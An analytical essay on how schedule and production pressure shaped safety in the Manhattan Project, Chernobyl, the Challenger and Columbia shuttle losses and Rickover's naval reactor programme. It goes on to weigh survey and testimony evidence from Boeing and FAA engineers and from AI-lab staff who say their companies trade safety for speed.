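Ford and Uber set their own deadlines, but in the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet nuclear industry and the space shuttle programme, the government set the schedule, paid for the work and largely judged its safety.

### The bomb after the German threat

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because physicists feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1944. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes him as reasoning at the time that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. The German army had given up on a bomb in 1942, but the Allies did not find out for another two years. Like the American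 officers who overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, the Allies hurried partly because they did not know how far their rival had got.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Rotblat asked to leave the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

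Work on the atomic bomb sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told a security hearing in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to save time than between the surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima that August. The war against Japan was a new reason for haste, and President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked by the time he met Stalin at Potsdam in July. The scientists tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, the day before the conference opened. To keep the test secret, the army did not warn the people who lived nearby.

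The new reason was serious, since the war in the Pacific was still killing large numbers of people. But few scientists seem to have reconsidered the work when the German threat ended. Rotblat wrote that the motive for staying he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he believed, had no moral scruples and left it to others to decide how to use their work. He wrote this 40 years later, without numbers, about people who had stayed when he left, so it is poor evidence of how common each motive was. Fear for one's career is a familiar kind of pressure from above, but curiosity makes scientists as keen to finish as the general in charge, even without pressure.

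Security officers also kept Rotblat's argument from spreading. They had compiled a file accusing him of spying, and although he showed that it was false, they forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Under that order, a colleague with the same doubts would not have known that anyone had acted on them. According to an interview summary from Digital Commonwealth, the officers nearly blocked his departure. Miller calls him the only physicist to leave on ethical grounds.

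Two fatal accidents happened at Los Alamos after the wartime deadline passed. Physicists there measured how close a plutonium core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a heavy brick onto a core. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was using the tip of a screwdriver to hold half of a metal shell above the same core, without the spacers that should have kept the halves apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control.

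Neither man was racing Germany or Japan, so their deaths are weak evidence that deadlines cause fatal accidents. The deaths fit better with a wartime habit that survived because it usually worked. But habit does not fully explain Slotin's death, because he knew how Daghlian had died, and Enrico Fermi had reportedly warned him that the method would kill him too.

### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

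On 26 April 1986, one of the four reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The explosion and radiation killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within months, and fallout spread across Europe. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two faults that combined that night.

The first fault was that steam could increase the reactor's power. In an RBMK, graphite keeps the chain reaction going, while the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so under some conditions a rise in power makes more steam, which raises the power further. The second fault was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite beneath the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod came down from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and increased the reaction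 there. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that Soviet engineers discovered the control rods' effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but made none. People apparently thought that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had already pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened there or why.

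The IAEA's advisers mention production pressure only in general terms, saying that the Soviet regulator was too weak to counter it. Histories of the Chernobyl accident describe how it affected the test during which the accident happened. The test was meant to show whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. The plant should have passed it before the reactor went into service, but managers accepted the reactor without it in December 1983, in time for the year-end plan. On 25 April 1986, when the staff were about to try again, the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to keep generating. The test began about nine hours late, with a different shift.

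The delay made the reactor harder to control. While it ran at half power, the core built up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. When the operators reduced the power further, it fell almost to zero. They withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it again, reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, and started the test anyway.

The grid controller's request is the clearest sign of production pressure on the day, and it probably contributed to the accident. But it was an ordinary request for a power station, and a sound reactor would have survived it. The failure to make repairs in the three years after the discovery at Ignalina matters more. After the accident, Soviet engineers sped up the rods, put more absorbers in the core and used richer fuel. Absorbers and richer fuel make electricity more expensive, which may be why nobody had acted earlier. However, the IAEA's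 advisers write that the matter was apparently forgotten, and they do not give cost as the motive.

In 1986 the same advisory group had blamed the operators, relying on what Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna. Six years later it withdrew several of the charges:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | The advisers' view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though one should have |
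| They switched off the emergency cooling, against procedure | The chief engineer could approve this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| They left too few control rods in the core | They did break this rule, but did not know why it mattered for safety |

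The operators could not easily check how many rods' worth of control they had left, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The advisers still criticised them severely for changing the test on the spot while the reactor was in an unplanned state.

The Soviet scientists in Vienna had not mentioned the fault in the rods. They acknowledged it in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it. Western nuclear companies had little reason to press the Soviets, since they needed to assure the public that such an accident could not happen at home. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that the companies' spokesmen stressed how different the RBMK was from Western reactors and repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error.

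Dyatlov (1995) complained in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* that even the revised account was inaccurate. He had supervised the test as the plant's deputy chief engineer and went to prison for it, so he had an interest in blaming the design. The IAEA's advisers still used his testimony on why the power had fallen.

Chernobyl is therefore better evidence about secrecy than about haste. Boeing also did not tell pilots about MCAS, but after the first crash the airlines knew there was something to ask about. The operators at Chernobyl got no such warning from the earlier accident at the Leningrad plant.

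### The joint in the shuttle's booster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas.

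Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick. If the first leaked, the second was supposed to hold. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had won the contract in 1973 mainly on cost, although NASA's evaluators ranked its design last of four. In a pressure test in 1977, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, objected strongly. In a January 1978 memo, they wrote that they saw "no valid reason for not designing to accepted standards". They sent another memo a year later. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

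In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring sealing a booster joint, nearly a fifth of the ring's thickness. It was the worst damage the commission found on the first ring of any such joint recovered after a flight, but nobody reported it at the next flight's top-level review. In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup. In July 1985, after more damage, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row, and the top officials in the launch decision chain did not know it existed.

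### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required frequent launches. It once planned a flight every week. By 1985 the target had fallen to 24 a year by 1990, but NASA flew only nine in 1985, and the Rogers Commission doubted that it could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986. The two simulators could train crews for only 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA had deferred buying spare parts, so technicians took parts from one shuttle to use in another. They replaced 45 of Challenger's parts this way before its last flight. Some contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious error with liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to launch.

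These figures show that the organisation was overworked, but they do not connect the workload to the O-rings. The commission found that NASA had traded safety for time more directly in a different project. NASA planned to launch two spacecraft in May 1986 on the Centaur, a rocket stage full of volatile fuel, carried inside the shuttle. Missing the launch meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. Engineers had designed safety improvements for a later military version, but managers left them off the first two rockets because of the rush. After the Challenger accident, NASA allotted more than $75 million to add them. Neither rocket flew on the shuttle, so nobody knows whether leaving them off would have mattered.

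There was also a rumour that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit in time for the president's State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role in the launch decision denied under oath that there had been any outside pressure, and the commission found no evidence of it. The political pressure had come years earlier, through the flight rate the shuttle was expected to achieve.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

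On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for Florida was 22°F (−6°C) before dawn and 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. The coldest O-ring on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. On that flight, gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease jet black. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack, and with warm rubber to pushing in a sponge. If the ring moved too slowly, gas would get past it before it sealed the joint.

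At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time Thiokol told NASA managers by telephone that they should wait until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Judson Lovingood, at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Stanley Reinartz, Lovingood's superior, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed an answer, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

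A larger teleconference began at 8:45. After the engineers presented their charts, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning and objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

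At about 10:30 Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch with photographs and a sketch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers.

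| | At about 10 p.m. | At about 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson, Thiokol engineers | Against launching | Still against, but outside the decision |
| Lund, Thiokol's engineering chief | Against launching below 53°F | In favour |
| Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager | Could not recommend a launch | Read out and signed the recommendation to launch |
| Hardy, Marshall | Disagreed with Thiokol but would not overrule it | Accepted Thiokol's new advice |
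| Mulloy, Marshall | Saw no reason in the data to delay | Unchanged |

Thiokol's managers argued that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far, in 1981, and still seal. In tests, rings had sealed with cuts of 0.125 inches, which is only 2.4 times the 1981 damage. Both figures measure how much rubber a ring can lose, whereas the engineers were worried about how fast a cold ring would move.

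When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing against the launch in person and said he would not want to explain it to a board of inquiry. At about 11:30, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. In the morning an ice crew measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster, where the joint would fail. The crew did not report it because no rule covered surface temperature. Challenger lifted off about two hours late, with the air at 36°F.

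Much of the argument had been about two flights. The January 1985 flight had the worst leak, at 53°F, but a flight in October 1985 had leaked at 75°F, so temperature did not seem decisive. The pattern was clearer across all the flights. According to the commission's findings as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), only four of 21 launches at 61°F or above had shown heat damage to O-rings, while every colder launch had. Challenger's was the 25th flight, so there had been three colder launches before it. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the seven damaged flights was about 2 per cent. This figure somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose the 61-degree line afterwards. But NASA kept asking the engineers for this comparison, and they could have made most of it that night from data they already had.

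### Schedule pressure or accepted risk

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony supports this. He said that contractors normally had to prove to Marshall that a rocket was ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that this standard was unreasonable, because five of the six joints held and so no engineer could have proved that they would all fail.

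Mason, however, said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied asking Thiokol to reconsider. Hardy had in effect given Thiokol a veto, and the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its first answer. The commission's point was roughly that a supplier that depends on one customer may be unwilling to use such a veto, but no witness admitted to thinking about the contract.

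The commission also stressed poor communication, and thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the top officials had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that the drive for 24 flights a year had created pressure, but it disputed the emphasis on communication. It mainly blamed years of poor technical decisions by people at NASA and Thiokol who knew about the problem with the joint and did not fix it.

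In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tested whether rule violations and misconduct explained the launch, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes. She concluded that managers had not knowingly broken any rule. When an O-ring came back damaged, engineers studied it, explained the damage, and calculated that the joint still had a margin. They recorded the damage as an acceptable risk, and the next safe flight seemed to prove them right. Slightly worse damage then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, production pressure shaped what people regarded as good enough, so nobody had to weigh lives against the launch schedule.

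Good evidence supports this. Mulloy had the authority to waive the launch constraint and did so openly within his own project. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joint. NASA did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and logging it would have brought it to Aldrich's office. Boisjoly himself had been content to keep flying with imperfect joints as long as the temperature was within the range of earlier flights.

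But not everyone came to see the risk as normal. Marshall's engineers had called the design unacceptable in the 1970s. Vaughan's claim that no one broke a rule is also open to doubt. Aldrich testified that Marshall and NASA headquarters had bypassed him when they reviewed the joint in the summer of 1985, contrary to the programme's documented reporting channels. McDonald thought that launching below 40°F went beyond what the motor was qualified for. Like Rasmussen's drift model, Vaughan's explanation is also easier to apply after an accident than to test before one.

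Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years from 1981 to 1985, when small steps and safe flights made damaged seals look acceptable, than for the night before the launch. Launching at a temperature more than 20 degrees colder than any before was a large step, and the engineers said so. Schedule pressure and a customer's displeasure better explain why their managers overruled them, though the managers' familiarity with leaking O-rings made this easier.

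### Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the date for launching a major section of the International Space Station, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to it. Columbia's science mission did not go to the station, but grounding the fleet to deal with foam would have put that date at risk. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers let the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's, go ahead before they had solved the problem.

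Foam, like O-ring damage, had become familiar because earlier shuttles had survived it. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing taken from the ground or from orbit but did not get them, partly because managers wanted evidence of danger first, and getting that evidence required the pictures. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* applies Vaughan's term to both accidents and lists production pressure, a businesslike concern for efficiency, and deference to hierarchy and rules as features of the culture that persisted from the first to the second. Vaughan largely wrote the official board's chapter on NASA's history, so its findings do not independently confirm her theory. NASA reorganised its safety work after each accident.

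### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982. The programme was secret, and it was urgent because the Navy wanted a nuclear submarine before the Soviet Union had one. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, got under way on nuclear power in January 1955.

Rickover saved time by building a full-size version of the reactor on land in Idaho while work on the submarine continued. He put it in a hull section as cramped as the submarine's, so that his engineers would meet the submarine's problems ashore. In 1953 they ran it for as long as a submarine would take to cross the Atlantic. He interviewed officers for the programme himself. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, so a contractor's manager could not settle a problem before Rickover heard of it. McDonald, by contrast, had to argue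 with the NASA managers who wanted to launch, and the officials above them did not hear about the argument.

Rickover also accepted delays. In September 1954, shortly before the Navy was due to commission Nautilus, a small steam pipe burst during tests at the dock. The shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe and could not be sure where else it had done so. Rickover ordered the yard to replace all the suspect pipe. The commissioning ceremony went ahead, but the submarine stayed at the dock until January.

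The US Navy reports that its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. Two other military programmes had fatal reactor accidents in 1961. One, at an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho, killed three men. In the other, a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its cooling, and radiation killed eight of the crew within weeks. Urgency and military control are therefore not enough to explain a bad record.

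The Navy's record of no meltdowns in 7,000 reactor-years is weaker statistical evidence than it may seem. Civilian power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate, we would expect 1.75 meltdowns in the Navy's 7,000 reactor-years, with about a one in six chance of none. Naval reactors are also smaller, the Navy had generous budgets, and outsiders cannot check much of what it reports. But the record has lasted more than 40 years since Rickover left, which suggests that it did not depend on him alone.

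Careful work on the reactor did not make the rest of the submarine safe. The nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard. Navy investigators thought a leaking pipe had probably made the reactor shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. Rickover's staff later shortened the procedure for restarting a reactor, because the original, more cautious one took longer than the crew of a sinking submarine might have. In 1968 the Navy lost another nuclear submarine, the *Scorpion*, after cutting short its overhaul.

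### When the state sets the date

Secrecy did most harm where it kept warnings from the people who needed them, such as the operators at Chernobyl. Rickover's Navy programme kept its reactors secret from outsiders but demanded bad news from its own staff and contractors, so secrecy alone does not explain why state pressure is dangerous. NASA was far more open than either the Navy or the Soviet programme, but its top officials still did not hear about the O-rings.

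The lack of an outside regulator is a similar case. The Soviet regulator had no real independence, and no outside agency had to approve a shuttle launch. NASA had safety staff, but the Rogers Commission found that nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference. Rickover had outside reviewers, but no outside regulator licensed his reactors, so safety depended heavily on who was in charge, and the Navy was fortunate to have him. The 737 MAX had an outside regulator, but it had handed much of its work to Boeing.

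Political deadlines are perhaps the most distinctive feature of these government programmes. Officials set dates to fit a summit meeting, a year-end plan or a promised flight rate, with little regard for how long the work would take. Companies do this too, but they can usually estimate what a delay will cost. Boeing's contract with Southwest, for example, put a price on simulator training. Nobody could calculate the harm of telling Stalin about the bomb a week late, so it was not obvious when waiting would be worthwhile.

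A government can also remove pressure that it has created. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces a passage in which the Rogers Commission said that the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way into space had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. In August 1986 Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, and the Air Force bought more unmanned rockets for its own satellites. The shuttle did not fly again until September 1988, 32 months after the Challenger launch, which Thiokol had initially asked NASA to postpone until the afternoon.

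## What engineers and AI staff report

After the Challenger accident killed seven people, a commission questioned those involved, and so the public learned that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. Engineers on projects that never had an accident seldom get to testify, but surveys can reach them. At Boeing, several surveys asked similar questions over six years. For frontier AI developers, there are petitions, resignation letters and unnamed sources, which are much harder to quantify.

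### Boeing's delegated engineers

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39 per cent, or about 200 people, said they had perceived undue pressure. Four in five of those had experienced it more than once, according to the House Transportation Committee. The causes they named included heavy workloads, schedules and their double role as Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives.

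Some engineers designed a system for Boeing and then certified it for the FAA, according to *From WSJ*, a pilots' forum's copy of a *Wall Street Journal* article. The article reports that 15 per cent of respondents had felt pressure "several times" or "frequently", and that 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting pressure, although more than 80 per cent trusted the reporting procedures.

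The 39 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the survey asked about "potential undue pressure", which could mean anything from an awkward conversation to a threat. Bloomberg reported that the survey covered work on a range of airliners, so the figure is not specific to the MAX. When Congress asked about it in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but that does not show whether they reported it.

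Boeing ran similar surveys in 2019 and 2022. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* gives most of the 2022 results, and Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives the 2019 response rate.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | More than 520 people | 60% of about 1,000 | 71% of just over 1,000 |
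| Perceived undue pressure or interference | 39% | 44% | 14% |
| Feared retaliation or other consequences for reporting it | 29% | 37% | 24% |

Because some employees did not respond, the share of the whole group who felt pressure can only be given as a range. In 2019, 60 per cent responded, and 44 per cent of those reported pressure, which is 26 per cent of the whole group. The true figure would be 26 per cent if none of the non-respondents had felt pressure and 66 per cent if all of them had. The same calculation for 2022 gives a range of 10 to 39 per cent. At least about a quarter of these engineers therefore felt pressure in 2019, the year of the second crash. The ranges overlap, so the fall by 2022 is not certain, but non-respondents would have had to differ greatly from respondents to cancel it.

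Boeing paid for the 2022 survey, but Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, designed and ran it. He said that those who saw interference as a problem mostly cited past examples, and that about 20 per cent of staff at any large multinational fear retaliation. Asked directly whether interference had changed, 49 per cent said it had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it had got worse. These answers suggest a smaller improvement than the fall from 44 to 14 per cent does. The wording of the main question may also have changed between surveys.

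The FAA's own interviews produced a worse result. Between May and July 2021, the agency interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 people in Boeing's delegated unit, and 11 voiced concerns about their independence, according to Aviacionaldia (2021). If the 32 were a random sample, the share across the unit could have been anywhere from 20 to 52 per cent. Boeing told Stars and Stripes (2021) that it took the matter "with the utmost seriousness" and was working to protect the unit's independence.

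FAA enforcement suggests that the complaints had some basis in fact. In August 2020 the agency proposed penalties of $1.25 million over the structure of Boeing's delegated unit and undue pressure on its members at the 787 factory in South Carolina (Werfelman, 2020). The following year Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million for violations that again included undue pressure.

In a later case, two Boeing engineers in the delegated unit insisted that the company redo an analysis to comply with new FAA guidance. They prevailed after nearly six months of argument, with the FAA's backing. Their union, SPEEA (2024), alleges that managers punished them in their next performance reviews. This is the union's account, but it fits what an expert panel found when it examined Boeing's safety culture. According to The Air Current, the panel thought a reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for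 retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions on pay and furloughs.

### The regulator's own staff

In December 2019 the FAA surveyed its safety employees on their views, including how they felt about delegating certification work to Boeing, according to Claims Journal (2020). The House Transportation Committee asked for the results and noted that the survey included staff who worked on the delegation programme (*Amid Ongoing Investigation into the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

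The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the results showed a pattern of senior FAA officials "rolling over for industry". *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* reports that the agency's head, Stephen Dickson, called it unacceptable that some employees lacked confidence that anyone took their safety concerns seriously, and promised a new programme for reporting them. Dickson had more reason than DeFazio to play the findings down, so his admission is better evidence that the problem was real. A Boeing engineer who did go to the FAA might therefore have reached an official who felt much the same pressure.

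### Software engineers and AI ethics staff

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected ethical concerns from people who build software, with 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Even engineers with some standing in their firms often could not get a concern resolved. Insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they felt able to do.

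For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, and identified three obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, so ethics competed with launch deadlines. Ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees depended on. These obstacles made it personally risky to raise an issue, especially for people from marginalised groups.

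The second obstacle is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of hard-to-measure work losing out. The studies give good evidence that this happens in technology companies, and of how it happens. They can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers set out to collect concerns, not to count the people who had none. Many of the concerns were also about a product's purpose, and more testing would not resolve an engineer's objection to building a surveillance tool, for example.

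### What AI experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, run in late 2025 with 272 experts from many countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see those of their peers, and may then revise their own. In three rounds, the experts judged how severe the harm from each of 24 risks was likely to be over five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

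The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 if organisations and governments carried on as they were, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophic harm (95 per cent interval 12.0 to 21.6), compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. In a second scenario, with practical countermeasures in place, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. The panel apparently considered racing one of the more serious dangers, and one that people could reduce.

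These figures are weaker evidence about racing than they look. The experts rated a definition that already included competition "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so they did not have to decide whether competition has that effect. Saeri and colleagues state that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Because the threshold treats $100 billion in losses like a million deaths, two experts could also give the same answer while imagining very different events. Finally, the panel was forecasting, and few of its members could report from experience whether a frontier developer had dropped a test to meet a launch date.

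### AI staff in 2026

AI staff who report pressure to trade safety for speed have mostly done so in public statements, often after leaving. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned with an open letter. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as saying that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The longer extract in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* sounds less like an accusation. In it, Sharma wrote that he had seen in himself, in the organisation and in society at large how hard it was to live by one's values. He named no decision that pressure had changed.

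Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly attacked its safety practices, drew more support. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Their support matters because they had more to lose than he did once he had left.

Curi also reports that more than 1,000 people backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. It is one of several letters signed by staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The share of staff who signed can't be calculated without knowing how many people could have signed. Signing may not have been an act of dissent, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published an essay making a similar case. Employees who signed think the industry is moving too fast, but they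 haven't necessarily seen anyone cut a safety test.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In October he published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to CNA's summary, OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and Robinson thinks this has become too dangerous for systems as capable as the current ones. He wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary. He wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

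OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements can be true, because a company may stop for a danger it has recognised and still be too hurried to notice others. Boeing, for example, grounded the MAX over suspect turbine discs but left MCAS unchanged. The passages CNA quotes describe the general level of care. They deserve attention because of Robinson's job, but a reader cannot check them as one could check the date of a memo.

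In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies' unreleased models could not be safely released. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the two companies. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

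That fear is a prediction about unreleased models, so the executives had not yet done what their staff feared. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and cited a delay in training a recent model. It added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is a fair point and also a reason to worry about haste before release.

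### A former employee's case against Anthropic

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) contains the most developed argument of these statements. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left about three months before publishing the letter in late November. He left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

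He argues that if Anthropic's staff believe the company will handle AI more responsibly than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that would slow it down. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked the company falling behind. He cites changes to the company's published policies, including the removal of a commitment to pause development under certain conditions.

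Zarkesh then argues that the company now has a reason to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to defend its own speed on safety grounds. This adds to the replacement excuse the point that people who rely on it have an interest in believing the replacement would be worse. If Zarkesh is right, a company that races for safety's sake also has a motive to keep its enmity high, whereas the 2013 race model treats enmity between teams as fixed.

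Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals could be correct, in which case the company would hold it even without the motive. Zarkesh offers outsiders no way to tell whether the opinion comes from the motive or from accurate judgment. He wrote after three months of conversations with people including employees of rival companies. But he also credits Anthropic with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers to safety work, and he acknowledges that OpenAI may favour rules that suit its own position. Anthropic declined to comment, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider.

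### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of frontier developers' staff on pressure and safety. Such a survey would be practical, since Anthropic surveys its employees. Landymore mentions answers from an internal survey in which staff worried about AI taking their own jobs. But no frontier developer has released figures like Boeing's, drawn from a known list of people, with a response rate and answers to the same question a few years later.

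The number of people who complain to a reporter is weak evidence of how common the complaint is. Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff. A reporter can find 25 unhappy sources whether 5 per cent of the staff (100 people) or 60 per cent (1,200) think executives trade safety for speed, and her article will read much the same. When sources are unnamed, readers also cannot tell whether they run safety tests or only heard about them from colleagues. A careful reporter checks this, but readers have to trust that she did.

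Money probably keeps some people quiet. Staff hold shares whose value depends on the company's success, and in May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise it and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after the report, but staff still face other risks. In October 2026 the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but the firings could discourage colleagues from talking to reporters.

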